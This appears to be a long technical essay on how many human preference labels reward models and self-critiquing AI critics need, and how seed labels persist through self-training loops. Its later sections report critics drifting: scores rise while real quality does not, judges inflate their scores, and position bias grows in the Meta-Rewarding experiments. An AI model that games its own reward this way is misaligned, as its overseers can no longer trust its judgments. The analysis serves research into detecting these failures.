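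Suppose the reliable region begins at a gap of +2. The team then reverses the labels of pairs below −2 without human review, because the reward model's scores point strongly to the opposite label. People label the pairs just above −2 first and work upwards until the batch is finished. The team trains the next reward model on the human-labelled pairs, repeated four times so that the other data doesn't outweigh them, and on the pairs with large positive gaps. It leaves out many of the doubtful pairs in between. The cycle then repeats with the new model's scores.

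To save effort, the team ran these cycles on a random quarter of each dataset. Each batch of human labels covered 4% of that quarter, or 1% of the full dataset. On HH-RLHF, which has 161,000 pairs, the reward model's accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6% after six batches, or about 9,700 labels. On TL;DR, which has 93,000 pairs, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% after seven batches, or about 6,500 labels. The same number of labels on randomly chosen HH-RLHF pairs raised accuracy by only about one point.

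An ablation with the weaker GPT-4o mini as the first labeller shows how much depends on handling the human labels properly:

| After five cycles | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Starting accuracy | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| No human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Human labels, without repeating them or filtering doubtful pairs | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| Full method | 87.7% | 83.7% |

Five cycles of self-correction without human input achieved almost nothing. The third row is just as important for budgeting, because it shows that about 8,000 human labels on HH-RLHF also achieved almost nothing when the team simply mixed them in with the AI labels.

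A developer with real annotators will probably need more than 6%, because the experiment collected no new human labels and used altered ones from existing datasets. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then reversed the 25% of HH-RLHF labels and 20% of TL;DR labels that conflicted with its predictions. They did this to remove annotators' mistakes, and a chat model trained on the altered HH-RLHF labels did perform better than one trained on the originals. But the process also gave each label some information from the whole dataset and made the labels unusually easy for a reward model to learn. Agreement of 89.6% would be remarkable with ordinary labels, given that OpenAI's labelers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

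The team also trained chat models on the resulting labels and compared them with a model trained only on example answers. On HH-RLHF, the model trained on RLTHF's labels won 58.1% of comparisons. The model trained on the complete set of altered human labels won 55.7%, and the one trained on GPT-4o's labels alone won 49.2%. RLTHF's 2.4-point lead over the complete set is about as large as the margin of error, so it is safer to treat the two as similar.

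Targeting can miss consistent mistakes, and this experiment was poorly suited to reveal that. Targeting selects labels that don't fit the pattern, and a consistent mistake is part of the pattern. If GPT-4o always preferred long answers, the reward model would learn that preference, long answers would score well above short ones, and people would rarely see those pairs. Xu and colleagues have a user check a few of the most confident labels at the start, but these cover fewer than 0.1% of the pairs. It would therefore be a mistake to use targeting to choose all the pairs that people label. Choosing perhaps a fifth of them at random loses some efficiency, but it gives the developer a chance of finding mistakes that the model makes confidently.

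Developers can also extend a small set of human labels by making variations of the labelled pairs. In *Limited Preference Data?*, Tao, Du and Li (2025) start with 1,000 pairs and work with embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each answer inside a language model. They train a small network to compress and reconstruct these embeddings, then add a little noise to the compressed versions to produce new pairs, which keep the labels of the originals. They report that this gives better reward models than adding pairs written out as text, and that it generates pairs 18 times as fast.

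They also prove that the gap in quality between two synthetic answers is at least the original gap minus an amount that grows with the noise and the reconstruction error. A clear preference is therefore preserved, though a close one may be reversed. The variations can make a reward model less sensitive to irrelevant detail, but they contain no new human judgments. If none of the 1,000 pairs involves a condolence letter, the variations won't show what people want from one. The method also suits only scalar models, because a critic that writes evaluations needs to read text and the variations aren't text.

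### The cases side by side

| Case | Human input | Total | What the share counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Rewarding, judging examples only | 1,630 | 12,536 | Evaluations that match human rankings: 13% | Agreement with people rose from 65.1% to 81.7% |
| Self-Rewarding, with instruction examples | 4,830 | 15,736 | All human-derived training examples: 31% | Same model |
| Self-Taught Evaluators, Wang and colleagues | 0 | 20,582 prompts | New preference labels: 0% | RewardBench score rose from 75.4 to 88.3 |
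| RM-NLHF, as tested by Li and colleagues | 12,000 | 60,000 | Pairs with human explanations: 20% | 66.3, against 65.9 without explanations (Qwen) |
| EnGRICH, Li and colleagues | 12,000 | 60,000 | Pairs with human explanations: 20% | 69.2, against 65.9 without explanations (Qwen) |
| RLTHF on HH-RLHF, Xu and colleagues | About 9,700 | 161,000 | Simulated human labels: 6% | Accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6% |
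| RLTHF on TL;DR, Xu and colleagues | About 6,500 | 93,000 | Simulated human labels: 7% | Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Roughly 100,000 | 26 million | Human labels, estimated: 0.4% | 85.8, against 73.8 for the best earlier open model |

The results come from different tests, so a higher number in one row doesn't mean a better critic. The project with the smallest nonzero share, 0.4%, has by far the most human labels.

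### What raises and lowers the number

Subjective tasks usually need more labels, partly because people disagree about them. Suppose each label matches the majority view with probability p. As a rough rule from learning theory, the number of labels needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to

1 / (2p − 1)²

This factor is 2.2 at p = 0.84, the value implied by 73% agreement between labelers, and 6.3 at p = 0.70. The noisier task therefore needs almost three times as many labels. Having several people label each pair reduces the noise but uses more of the labeling budget.

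The EnGRICH experiments suggest that extra labels also improve a critic less on matters of taste. Training on verdicts alone raised the Qwen critic's score from 52.3 to 62.3 on RewardBench 2, which covers areas including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. On LitBench, a test of preferences between stories, its score rose only from 62.8 to 63.3, even though 6,000 of the training pairs came from LitBench's training set. The Gemma critic gained 11.5 points on RewardBench 2 and lost 0.4 on LitBench.

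Specialist fields probably need more human labels too, because a general model's first labels are less reliable there and fewer good public datasets exist. Xu and colleagues assume that the model doing the first labelling has at least a basic grasp of the task. If it does not, its confident labels may be wrong, and targeting will pick the wrong pairs for people to label. None of the experiments above tested a field such as law or medicine separately, so this is only an expectation.

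The starting model can matter more than thousands of labels. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (Ye, Greenlee-Scott et al., 2024) trained three scalar reward models on the same 5,000 human-labelled pairs and tested them on RewardBench's reasoning questions. The one built on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model scored 54.5%, and the one built on Cohere's 35-billion-parameter base model scored 71.8%. The third, built on Command R, scored 90.3%. Command R is the same Cohere model with further tuning, including on preferences, so it had already learned much of what it would otherwise have had to learn from the 5,000 labels.

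Good model-written critiques can partly make up for a weak starting model. Ye and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo critique each answer, then gave the reward model both the answers and the critiques. When they started from the 35-billion-parameter base model, training on 5,000 pairs with critiques worked better than training on 200,000 pairs without them, so the team equates one good critique with about 40 ordinary pairs. With critiques from Command R+, a weaker model, 5,000 pairs worked as well as about 90,000 pairs without critiques.

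That exchange rate doesn't apply everywhere. Critiques from a small Llama 2 model made the 7-billion-parameter reward model worse on several categories, and Command R did best without critiques. The reward model also needs a critique of every answer it scores later, so the developer saves on annotators but pays to run a second model throughout training. Since GPT-4 Turbo was a much stronger judge than the models it was helping, some of the gain is its judgment passed on to them.

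A weak first labeller matters less if people correct its mistakes. In the RLTHF experiments, GPT-4o mini started 2.6 points behind GPT-4o on HH-RLHF and 5.6 points behind on TL;DR. Once people had labelled 10% of the pairs, the difference was less than half a point on both. Mechanical checks also reduce the need for human labels.

### Finding the number for a particular critic

With so many influences, a developer will learn more from a small trial than from anyone else's percentage. The trial trains the same critic on increasing numbers of human labels and measures when more of them stop paying for themselves:

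1. Collect 4,000 human labels for training and a separate test set, using answers from the model that the critic will judge.
2. Draw a random 500 of the training labels, add 500 more to make 1,000, then extend the set to 2,000 and 4,000. Each set contains the previous one, so any improvement comes from the added labels.
3. Train a critic on each set from the same starting model. If the final mixture will include AI labels, include the same ones every time, because the question is what human labels add to them.
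4. Plot held-out agreement against the number of labels, with each doubling the same distance apart.
5. Estimate the gain from the next doubling, and stop if it is worth less than the labels would cost.

The last step requires a price for a percentage point of agreement. One way to set it is to find the cheapest way to gain a point without buying more labels. If running the critic several times and taking a vote would gain a point for $10,000 of extra computing, there is no reason to pay more than $10,000 for labels that would gain the same point.

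The numbers below are invented. Each label costs $3, and a point of agreement is worth $10,000.

| Human labels | Cost of the added labels | Held-out agreement | Gain | Value of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | $1,500 | 66.0% | – | – |
| 1,000 | $1,500 | 69.5% | 3.5 points | $35,000 |
| 2,000 | $3,000 | 72.0% | 2.5 points | $25,000 |
| 4,000 | $6,000 | 73.6% | 1.6 points | $16,000 |
| 8,000 (forecast) | $12,000 | 74.6% | 1.0 point | $10,000 |

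Each gain is roughly two-thirds of the one before, which gives the forecast of 1.0 point. The next 4,000 labels would cost $12,000 and bring an improvement worth $10,000, so the developer stops at 4,000. At $2 a label, they would cost $8,000 and be worth buying.

The test set has to be large enough to detect gains this small. With 2,000 test pairs, and two critics that disagree on 15% of them, the margin of error on the difference is about 1.7 points, slightly more than the gain from the last measured doubling. Fitting a smooth curve through all the points is therefore more reliable than using the final step alone. Training two or three critics on different random sets of 500 and 1,000 labels also helps, since results from small sets vary a lot by chance. At $3 each, 2,000 test labels cost $6,000, as much as the last doubling.

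If the curve levels off near 84%, roughly the limit set by disagreement among labelers, the critic has learned most of what it can from these labels. A plateau at 74% points to another problem, such as a weak starting model, unclear guidelines, or too many AI labels mixed in with the human ones, as in the RLTHF ablation. The curve may also still be rising at 4,000 labels. In the experiments by Ye and colleagues, accuracy generally kept improving up to 200,000 pairs.

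Plotting a separate curve for each type of task can change the decision. Agreement on factual questions might stop improving at 1,000 labels while agreement on creative writing is still rising at 4,000, which a combined curve would not show. The developer could then stop labelling factual questions and spend the rest of the budget on creative writing. The trial measures only the critic, though. To find out how much the number of labels affects the model the critic trains, the developer has to repeat the whole loop with seed sets of different sizes.

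## Measuring how far the critic still depends on its first human labels

A developer can use a labelling trial to decide when to stop buying labels, but the trial doesn't measure how much those labels still matter once the critic has judged alone for several rounds. The critic's accuracy may depend on how many labels there were and how good they were, and its preferences may depend on who gave them. In the second case, other annotators would have produced an equally accurate critic that favours different answers.

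Accuracy scores don't reveal this dependence on particular people. Two critics can each agree with 75% of the same test labels and still disagree with each other on anything from none of the pairs to half of them, depending on how far their mistakes overlap. Four tests help to separate the two kinds of dependence:

| Test | What it can reveal | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking the seed | How much accuracy depends on the number of labels | Several training runs |
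| Reversing a share of the labels | How many random errors the critic can absorb | Several training runs |
| Replacing one source or group of annotators | Whether preferences depend on who did the labelling | A second set of labels and several training runs |
| Influence functions | Which labels push the critic in a given direction | About half a day of computing for 100,000 pairs, and a small trusted validation set |

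Most evidence on these tests comes from scalar reward models and chat models trained without a self-critique loop. The developer of a critic that runs in a loop has to repeat the test after each round.

### Shrinking the seed

To test how much accuracy depends on the seed labels, a developer can train separate critics on all, half and a quarter of the seed data, then put each through the same loop. If the critic with the full seed starts 3 points ahead and finishes 1 point ahead, the loop has made up for most of the missing labels. If its lead stays the same or grows, accuracy still depends on how many seed labels the critic had.

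Existing results don't settle how far a critic still depends on its first human labels. The EnGRICH critic improved with more human explanations, but Li and colleagues did not then run it on its own answers. In Self-Rewarding, agreement with people rose over two rounds, both of which built on a single seed set.

Small differences mean little without reruns on identical data. Training starts from a random number, also called a seed but unrelated to seed data, that sets the initial values of some weights and the order of the examples. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes an experiment that changed only this number. The variation between runs was roughly twice as large as the usual error bar, which leaves out chance in training.

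Three runs at each size are a sensible minimum, so three sizes require nine critics and nine loops. Using a small model keeps the compute manageable, though the result may not hold for a large one. Shrinking the seed won't show whether the choice of annotators matters, because if they all like long answers, a quarter of their labels will still favour long answers.

### Reversing some of the labels

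A developer can also reverse a randomly chosen share of the seed labels and retrain. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) did this with Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, training 56 reward models from two small base models with three or five runs per condition. For the smaller base model, reversing 10% of the labels lowered held-out accuracy by 0.9 points, but the reward model's preferred response changed on 11% of the test pairs. Reversing 30% lowered accuracy by 4.5 points and changed the preferred response on 20% of the pairs. Reversing 50% lowered accuracy by 17.4 points, to the level of guessing.

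Some of the 11% may come from ordinary variation between training runs, so this test needs clean reruns as well. Even so, the result shows that individual verdicts can change while accuracy barely moves.

Accuracy holds up because random reversals rarely change which answer the labels favour overall. Suppose 84% of labelers would prefer answer A, and someone reverses a share s of the labels. The share favouring A becomes

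0.84 × (1 − s) + 0.16 × s

With 20% of labels reversed, this is 70.4%, so A is still clearly ahead. The lead disappears only when s reaches 50%. But the signal is weaker, so the critic needs nearly three times as many labels to reach the same accuracy. HH-RLHF is large enough to make up for this, but a seed of 2,000 labels probably isn't, so the same error rate would do more damage there.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a milder version of the test, in which some labels are replaced with random ones. A reward model scored 84.3% on RewardBench with clean labels, 80.4% with a quarter of them randomised and 75.7% with half randomised. With two possible labels, a random replacement matches the original about half the time, so randomising half of the labels reverses about a quarter of them. This helps explain why the model did so much better than Wu's did at 50%.

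Random reversals probably understate the harm that real mistakes do, because people tend to make mistakes on close calls. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest difference in reward, the smaller model changed 40% of its preferences. Reversing the 30% with the largest difference changed 23%.

A developer who uses such a critic in a loop and watches only its scores may see no sign of trouble. Wu had reward models choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and judged their choices with a model trained on clean labels. The model trained with half its labels reversed chose no better than chance, but its own scores for the chosen answers kept rising as it had more answers to choose from.

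Wu found statistical tests that can detect when only 10% of the preferences are reversed, but they require several trained models or a reference model known to be clean. Serious errors can therefore go unnoticed. Wu notes that UltraFeedback contained a scoring bug for months after its release, until someone inspected the data by hand. Correcting the bug changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

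### Replacing the people behind the labels

Unlike random reversals, disagreements between the original annotators and a different group may have a consistent direction. The most direct evidence on this comes from models' own opinions. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, used American survey questions on which the majorities of two groups gave different answers: 200 that divided Democrats and Republicans, 156 that divided people by education and 104 by religion.

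For each division, the team built 11 training sets in which one group's share of the answers rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. They trained three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters by supervised fine-tuning, alone or followed by DPO, GRPO or both. They then counted how many of each model's answers matched each group's majority. If 160 answers match the Democrats and 40 match the Republicans, the agreement score is 160 / 200, or 0.8.

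The models exaggerated the imbalance in their training data when they answered reworded training questions. For example, a training set with 70% Democratic answers produced a model with an agreement score above 0.7. The models also leaned the same way, though less strongly, on questions that training had not covered. When they reasoned before answering, their scores stayed close to the mixture in the data. This suggests that a critic that writes an evaluation first may exaggerate less, but the study did not test critics.

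The team then checked whether later training could remove the first preference. They fine-tuned 11 copies of Llama 3.1 8B, with agreement scores from 0.00 to 0.99, and trained each again on every mixture. With a second round of supervised fine-tuning, some mixture between 40% and 60% rebalanced every copy. DPO on balanced data left the copies close to where they started, and the most one-sided ones needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach balance. In some runs that included GRPO, no mixture restored the balance.

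This matters for self-critique because developers commonly use the seed data for supervised fine-tuning and then train with DPO or reinforcement learning. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the first preference tended to survive that order of training even when the later data came from outside the model. In a self-critique loop, the critic produces the later labels, so they will probably do even less to change the first preference. This inference is indirect because the experiment measured the model's multiple-choice answers, not its judgments of other answers.

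The team also found that preferences can spread through data that contains no opinions. They had one-sided models answer 5,000 questions from a mathematics, general knowledge or common-sense dataset, then trained smaller models on those answers. In every combination they tried, the smaller models moved towards the opinions of the model that supplied the answers. AI labels in a seed mixture might carry preferences in the same way, although the team did not test preference labels.

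Testing a critic this way requires two groups to label the same pairs. Swapping UltraFeedback for HelpSteer3-Preference would change the prompts, answers and guidelines as well as the judges, so later analysis could not fully separate their effects.

Human judgments also vary from one day to the next. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same answers again after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 74% when they had first called an answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, and the questions were about how an assistant should use its memory of a user, where tastes may be less settled than on factual questions.

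People may not notice when a label misrepresents them. Wu asked 50 people to compare answers and explain some of their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had selected, and people objected only 18 times. So if two groups' labels lead to different critics, some of the difference may come from unstable judgments rather than lasting differences between the groups.

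### A seed-swap test with invented numbers

In this hypothetical example, a developer has 5,000 pairs of answers to requests for everyday advice. A group of nurses and a group of lawyers each label every pair. The developer trains three critics on each group's labels, using the same base model and settings and changing only the random seed. All six critics then judge 2,000 new pairs.

Critics from different seeds disagree on 18% of the new pairs, averaged over the nine possible combinations, while critics from the same seed disagree on 8%, averaged over both groups. The seed therefore accounts for about 10 percentage points of disagreement.

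A short calculation shows what the subtraction measures. For one pair of answers, let a be the probability that a critic trained on the nurses' labels picks answer A, and let b be the same probability for the lawyers' labels. Two nurse-trained critics disagree with probability 2a(1 − a), and two lawyer-trained critics with probability 2b(1 − b). A critic from each group disagrees with probability a(1 − b) + b(1 − a). Subtracting the average of the same-seed rates from this mixed rate leaves

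(a − b)²

The 10 points are the average of this quantity over all pairs. The two seeds could, for example, lead to reliably opposite verdicts on 10% of pairs and make no difference on the rest, or they could cause smaller shifts on many more pairs. It is therefore worth reading the pairs on which the two groups of critics differ most consistently.

This is an illustration, not a standard metric, and there is no accepted threshold for a large result. With 2,000 pairs, the margin of error on the 10 points is about 2 points, not counting randomness in training.

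The developer can separate lasting differences between the groups from unstable judgments by having the nurses label all the pairs again a few weeks later. If critics trained on the nurses' first and second sets of labels disagree on 13% of pairs, about 5 of the 10 points would come from variation in the nurses' own judgments and about 5 from the difference between nurses and lawyers.

Next, each of the original six critics runs through the loop, judging answers and training on its own verdicts. After each round, the developer repeats the comparison on the same 2,000 pairs:

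| Stage | Disagreement between seeds | Disagreement within a seed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 18% | 8% | 10 points |
| After one round | 17% | 10% | 7 points |
| After two rounds | 16% | 12% | 4 points |

The smaller difference means that the seed explains less of the disagreement, but 4 of the 6 points lost in this example come from critics with the same seed disagreeing more with each other. Chance has replaced some of the annotators' influence, which doesn't make the critics any better. It would be more encouraging if disagreement between seeds fell to 10% while disagreement within a seed stayed at 8%. Even then, the critics could all have converged on the same mistake, so the developer would still need fresh labels from both groups to check whether the critics had become more accurate.

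The base model is one possible shared influence. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading reward models based on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Two of them came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data. When they scored one-word answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is, the Gemma-based model ranked versions of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model ranked versions of "Freedom" highest.

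The team then trained its own reward models with identical data and settings, and the difference between the two families appeared again. It persisted surprisingly well when they varied the source and amount of preference data. A seed-swap test must therefore use one base model throughout, so that the base model's influence isn't attributed to the annotators. Repeating the test with another base model would help show which of the two matters more. If nurse-trained critics built on Llama and Gemma differ more from each other than nurse-trained and lawyer-trained critics both built on Llama, the choice of base model matters more than the choice of annotators.

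At $3 a label, the second group's labels cost $15,000, and the repeated set from the nurses costs another $15,000. The developer can avoid part of this cost by starting with a dataset in which several people scored each pair and splitting their scores into two seeds. This works only if the dataset records who gave each score.

Reruns can take little computing if the developer trains only a small part of the model. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same set of about 50,000 pairs to measure how much their scores varied. Each used a frozen 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, and only the small layer that produces the score was trained. The scores probably varied less than they would have if the whole model had been trained.

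### Estimating the effect of each label

A seed swap measures the effect of a whole set of labels, while influence functions estimate the effect of a single label without retraining the critic. They estimate only whether the critic would do better or worse on a chosen validation set if that label counted slightly more.

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied the method to scalar reward models. For each label they calculated

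influence = −(∇L_val)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss on that label, which gives the direction the label pulls the model's weights. ∇L_val is the gradient of the loss on the validation set. H, the Hessian, is the curvature of the training loss, which describes how firmly the rest of the data holds each weight in place. A positive result means that giving the label more weight would increase the validation loss, so the label is harmful as measured on the validation set.

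A critic with only one weight makes the calculation easy to follow. Suppose it judges by length alone, and 60 of its 100 training labels favour the longer answer. With the Bradley–Terry loss, training sets the weight w so that σ(w) = 0.60, which gives w = 0.405. The influence formula predicts that removing one of the 60 labels would lower w by

(1 − 0.60) / (0.60 × 0.40) / 100 = 0.0167

Retraining on the remaining 99 labels lowers it by 0.0168, so the estimate is very accurate. If the developer removes 30 of those labels at once, the formula predicts a fall of 0.50, but retraining gives 0.69. The method is more reliable for ranking single labels than for predicting the effect of removing a whole group of annotators.

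Real models have far too many weights for an exact calculation. Min and colleagues approximated the Hessian and compressed each label's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 pairs and an 8-billion-parameter model, preparing the gradients took 11.1 hours, and the influence calculation then took 92 seconds. An earlier method needed 28.8 hours. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) reports using only about 8,500 pairs of short summaries because of a tight computing budget.

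After computing the gradients, a developer can check for different biases with little extra computation by changing the validation set. To look for labels that favoured length for its own sake, Min and colleagues used validation pairs in which the better answer was concise. They then had people check the 100 labels in Anthropic's helpfulness data that the method rated most harmful. People judged 47 of them wrong, 38 right and 15 too close to call. In a random sample of 100 labels, they judged 13 wrong.

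This is a useful way to direct a small relabelling budget, since *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) warns that preference datasets may contain more than 20% noisy labels. But deleting every flagged label automatically would be a mistake, because more than a third of the flagged labels in the check were correct.

The results also depend heavily on the validation set. In a test with deliberately altered labels, the method scored 0.80 at finding length bias when the validation set came from Anthropic's data, but only 0.62 when it came from HelpSteer2 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). As few as 50 well-chosen validation pairs were enough, so the main difficulty is choosing them. If the validation labels come from the same annotators as the seed, the method will tend to rate labels as good when they reflect tendencies those annotators share.

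In a self-critique loop, an influence function for the first critic estimates only how a seed label changes that critic. It does not cover the later steps, in which the critic's verdicts change the model and the model writes different answers for the next round. A developer could use it to find a suspicious group of labels before the loop starts, then remove that group and rerun the loop to see what changes.

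### A theorem about dependence on the starting model

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a self-rewarding model's dependence on its initial version decays exponentially with the number of rounds, and offers this as an explanation for the success of methods like Self-Rewarding. If the result applied to human seed data, a poor choice of annotators would soon stop mattering.

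The theorem describes the initial model by its condition number, κ₀ (kappa), which is the average of 1/p over all prompts, where p is the probability that the model gives to its most likely answer. A model that is always certain has a condition number of 1, and a model with a p of 2% on every prompt has a condition number of 50.

Suppose the model trains on n comparisons in each of T rounds. The theorem limits how often the final model will give its own favourite answer a probability of 1 − δ or less. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, that share of prompts is at most

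1 / (γδ√n) × [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2) ]

γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the favourite answer and the runner-up, over all prompts and rounds. c is the smallest probability that any version of the model gives to its favourite answer. The condition number appears only in the second term inside the bracket, and the denominator of that term grows with every round.

With n = 10,000, c = 0.01 and κ₀ = 50, the bracket shrinks as follows:

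| Rounds | Term without κ₀ | Term with κ₀ | Bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 7.1 | 17.1 |
| 2 | 10.0 | 2.1 | 12.1 |
| 3 | 10.0 | 0.6 | 10.6 |
| 4 | 10.0 | 0.2 | 10.2 |

These values illustrate how the bound behaves but don't predict a failure rate. If δ is 0.5 and the favourite is twice as likely as the runner-up, four rounds give a bound of 0.29. The formula omits a logarithmic factor that is at least 9.2 here, which raises the bound to about 2.7. A share can't exceed 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing at these values, though a much larger n would lower the bound.

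### What the theorem leaves out

A more serious limitation is that the theorem doesn't involve human preference. The reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives it, with no input from a person, rubric or written judgment. A model therefore counts as successful when it gives high probability to its most likely answer, whether or not that answer is good. Fu and colleagues defend this reward as common in the literature and cite work in which it outperformed trained reward models on reasoning tasks. Still, this reward is quite different from a critic's comparison of two answers against a rubric.

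In the proof, a perfect update strengthens the model's first preference between two possible answers. It raises each answer's old probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales the results to add up to 1. β controls how strongly training holds the model near its previous version. (One equation in the paper's main text has 1/β in place of β, but β matches both the training loss and the proof.) At β = 1 the power is 2, so each update squares the odds. If a model gives answer A a 60% probability, the odds are 1.5 to 1, and one update raises them to 2.25 to 1, or 69%.

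The table follows that model and another that starts with the opposite preference:

| | Start | One update | Two updates | Three updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that prefers A: probability of A | 60% | 69% | 84% | 96% |
| Model that prefers B: probability of A | 40% | 31% | 16% | 4% |
| Gap between the models | 20 points | 38 points | 67 points | 92 points |
| Condition number of both models | 1.67 | 1.44 | 1.20 | 1.04 |

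The condition number improves identically for both models, even though they move towards opposite answers. The loop keeps each model's first judgment and makes the model more confident in it. The initial lack of confidence stops mattering, as the theorem states, but the initial choice of answer decides the outcome. If the 60% came from a few hundred human labels, those labels would permanently determine the model's answer.

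This happens much faster under the theorem's conditions, which require β to be no larger than roughly 1/√n, or 0.01 when n is 10,000. The power is then 101, so a single perfect update turns odds of 1.5 to 1 into about 600 quadrillion to 1. Real training would not reach that target in one round, but it would move towards it.

As the two-answer example shows, this reward amplifies a bias that appears as a slight preference for the wrong answer. This counts against Fu and colleagues' suggestion that the process protects a flawed initial model from amplifying its own biases.

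The bound is also not fully independent of the starting model, because the main text defines c as a minimum over every round, including round zero. The initial model therefore gives its most likely answer a probability of at least c on every prompt, and κ₀ cannot exceed 1/c. With c = 0.01, the largest possible κ₀ is 100, and the bracket starts at no more than 20 and ends near 10. Whatever the values, removing the influence of the initial condition number can at most halve the bracket.

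A weak initial model can permanently raise the remaining term, 1/√c, which is supposed to be an error floor independent of that model. If the initial model gives its most likely answer a probability of only 1% on even one prompt, c is at most 0.01 and the floor is at least 10.

The same definition undermines the paper's estimate of how many rounds are enough. That estimate is proportional to

log(cκ₀) / log(1 + √(nc))

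Because cκ₀ is at most 1, the result is at most zero. For the values in the example, it is about −0.3 rounds. The initial condition number's term is no larger than the floor from the first round on, so the later rounds had no large effect to remove.

The appendix instead requires every possible answer, not just the favourite, to have a probability of at least c. The claim still fails under this condition, because κ₀ cannot exceed 1/c. The condition also suits language models poorly. With c = 0.01, a prompt could have at most 100 possible answers, and repeated updates would soon push the probabilities of the losing answers below c. The proof step that uses this condition seems to need it only for the favourite answer, so the appendix may state it too strongly.

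### Evidence that first answers persist

A separate analysis supports the more pessimistic reading. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) study rewards that a model derives from its own confidence or from a majority vote among its answers. They prove that training on majority votes converges on the initial majority answer, whether it is right or wrong. The proof assumes that each update makes that answer more probable and that it remains the majority answer from round to round. They checked the second assumption in experiments.

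They also trained a small Qwen model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time. The reward was the average log-probability of the words in each answer, which is very close to the reward in Fu and colleagues' theorem. On 22 of the problems, training only strengthened the model's first preference. It corrected two wrong answers and made one right answer wrong.

When the team trained on a large set of problems with majority votes as rewards, accuracy at first rose as fast as it did with the correct answers as rewards. Later, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Training collapsed after about 1,000 steps even with their most stable settings.

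Reinforcing a wrong answer to one problem does not necessarily hurt performance on others. In another experiment, He and colleagues trained the model on six problems where the rewarded answer was mostly wrong, and it still learned to solve two problems it had not trained on. They suggest that becoming more confident helps wherever the model's most likely answer is already right. A critic's first preferences could likewise improve its judgment on some kinds of question while reinforcing its mistakes on others.

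He et al. explicitly exclude methods in which a model judges its own answers, such as Self-Rewarding. A written evaluation can bring in information that the first answer ignored, so a critic may correct some mistakes that its raw confidence would only reinforce. Experiments like the seed swap, repeated over several rounds, could measure how often this happens.

Checks from outside the model are a more dependable way to overturn an early mistake because, as He and colleagues point out, a compiler does not become a weaker checker as the model improves. Their own experiment used self-verification, which relies on the fact that checking an answer can be easier than finding it, and showed preliminary signs of sustained improvement without a collapse. Moonshot's updates to K2's critic also rely on outside checks, but these can't settle matters of taste, so the first annotators' preferences will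 probably last longest on those matters.

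## How a critic drifts and how to check it with new human labels

When a model trains on its own judgments, small errors in them can grow from round to round while the scores keep rising. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) is a good case because it tracks how the critic changed as well as the answers. Its models are several generations old, but later teams have run into many of the same faults.

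### A critic that judges its own judgments

Self-Rewarding trained the model to write answers its critic liked, but after the seed stage nothing trained the critic directly. A team from Meta, Berkeley and New York University tried to fill this gap by having the model compare its own judgments. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on the judging examples that Yuan and colleagues had built from Open Assistant rankings, then ran rounds with these steps:

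1. The model writes seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts.
2. It judges every answer 11 times on the five-point scale. The average scores determine which answers become the preferred and rejected ones.
3. For each prompt, the team picks the answer whose scores vary most, because the critic is least sure about it.
4. The model compares the judgments of that answer two at a time, in both orders, and decides which is more accurate. In this role it is called the meta-judge.
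5. The team fits Bradley–Terry scores to the results. The best and worst judgments form a preference pair.
6. DPO trains the model on the pairs of answers and the pairs of judgments together.

Suppose one judgment gives an answer 3 points because the answer ignores half the question, and another gives it 5. A good meta-judge would check whether that criticism is true. After one round of training, this meta-judge picked the judgment with the higher score in 97.7% of comparisons, up from 63.0% before.

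Training on pairs chosen this way makes the critic give high scores regardless of the answer's content. The team had successive critics score the same answers from the original Llama model. The average score rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 after two rounds, entirely because the critic had changed.

Position bias also grew. The meta-judge chose the judgment shown first in 44% of comparisons before the first round and 68% after it. When both judgments gave the same score, the rate rose from 48% to 88%. If the meta-judge picks the same winner in both orders, that winner is shown first in only one of them. At 88%, the verdict must therefore have flipped with the order for at least three-quarters of the equal-score pairs, ignoring ties. The team stopped training the critic to judge after the second round and reported that position bias had hindered further improvement.

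| Stage | Trained on judgments? | Agreement with human rankings | AlpacaEval 2 win rate, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | – | 63.2% | 25.5% |
| Round 1 | Yes | 57.7% | 27.9% |
| Round 2 | Yes | 66.6% | 32.7% |
| Round 3 | No | 63.4% | 35.5% |
| Round 4 | No | 63.0% | 39.4% |

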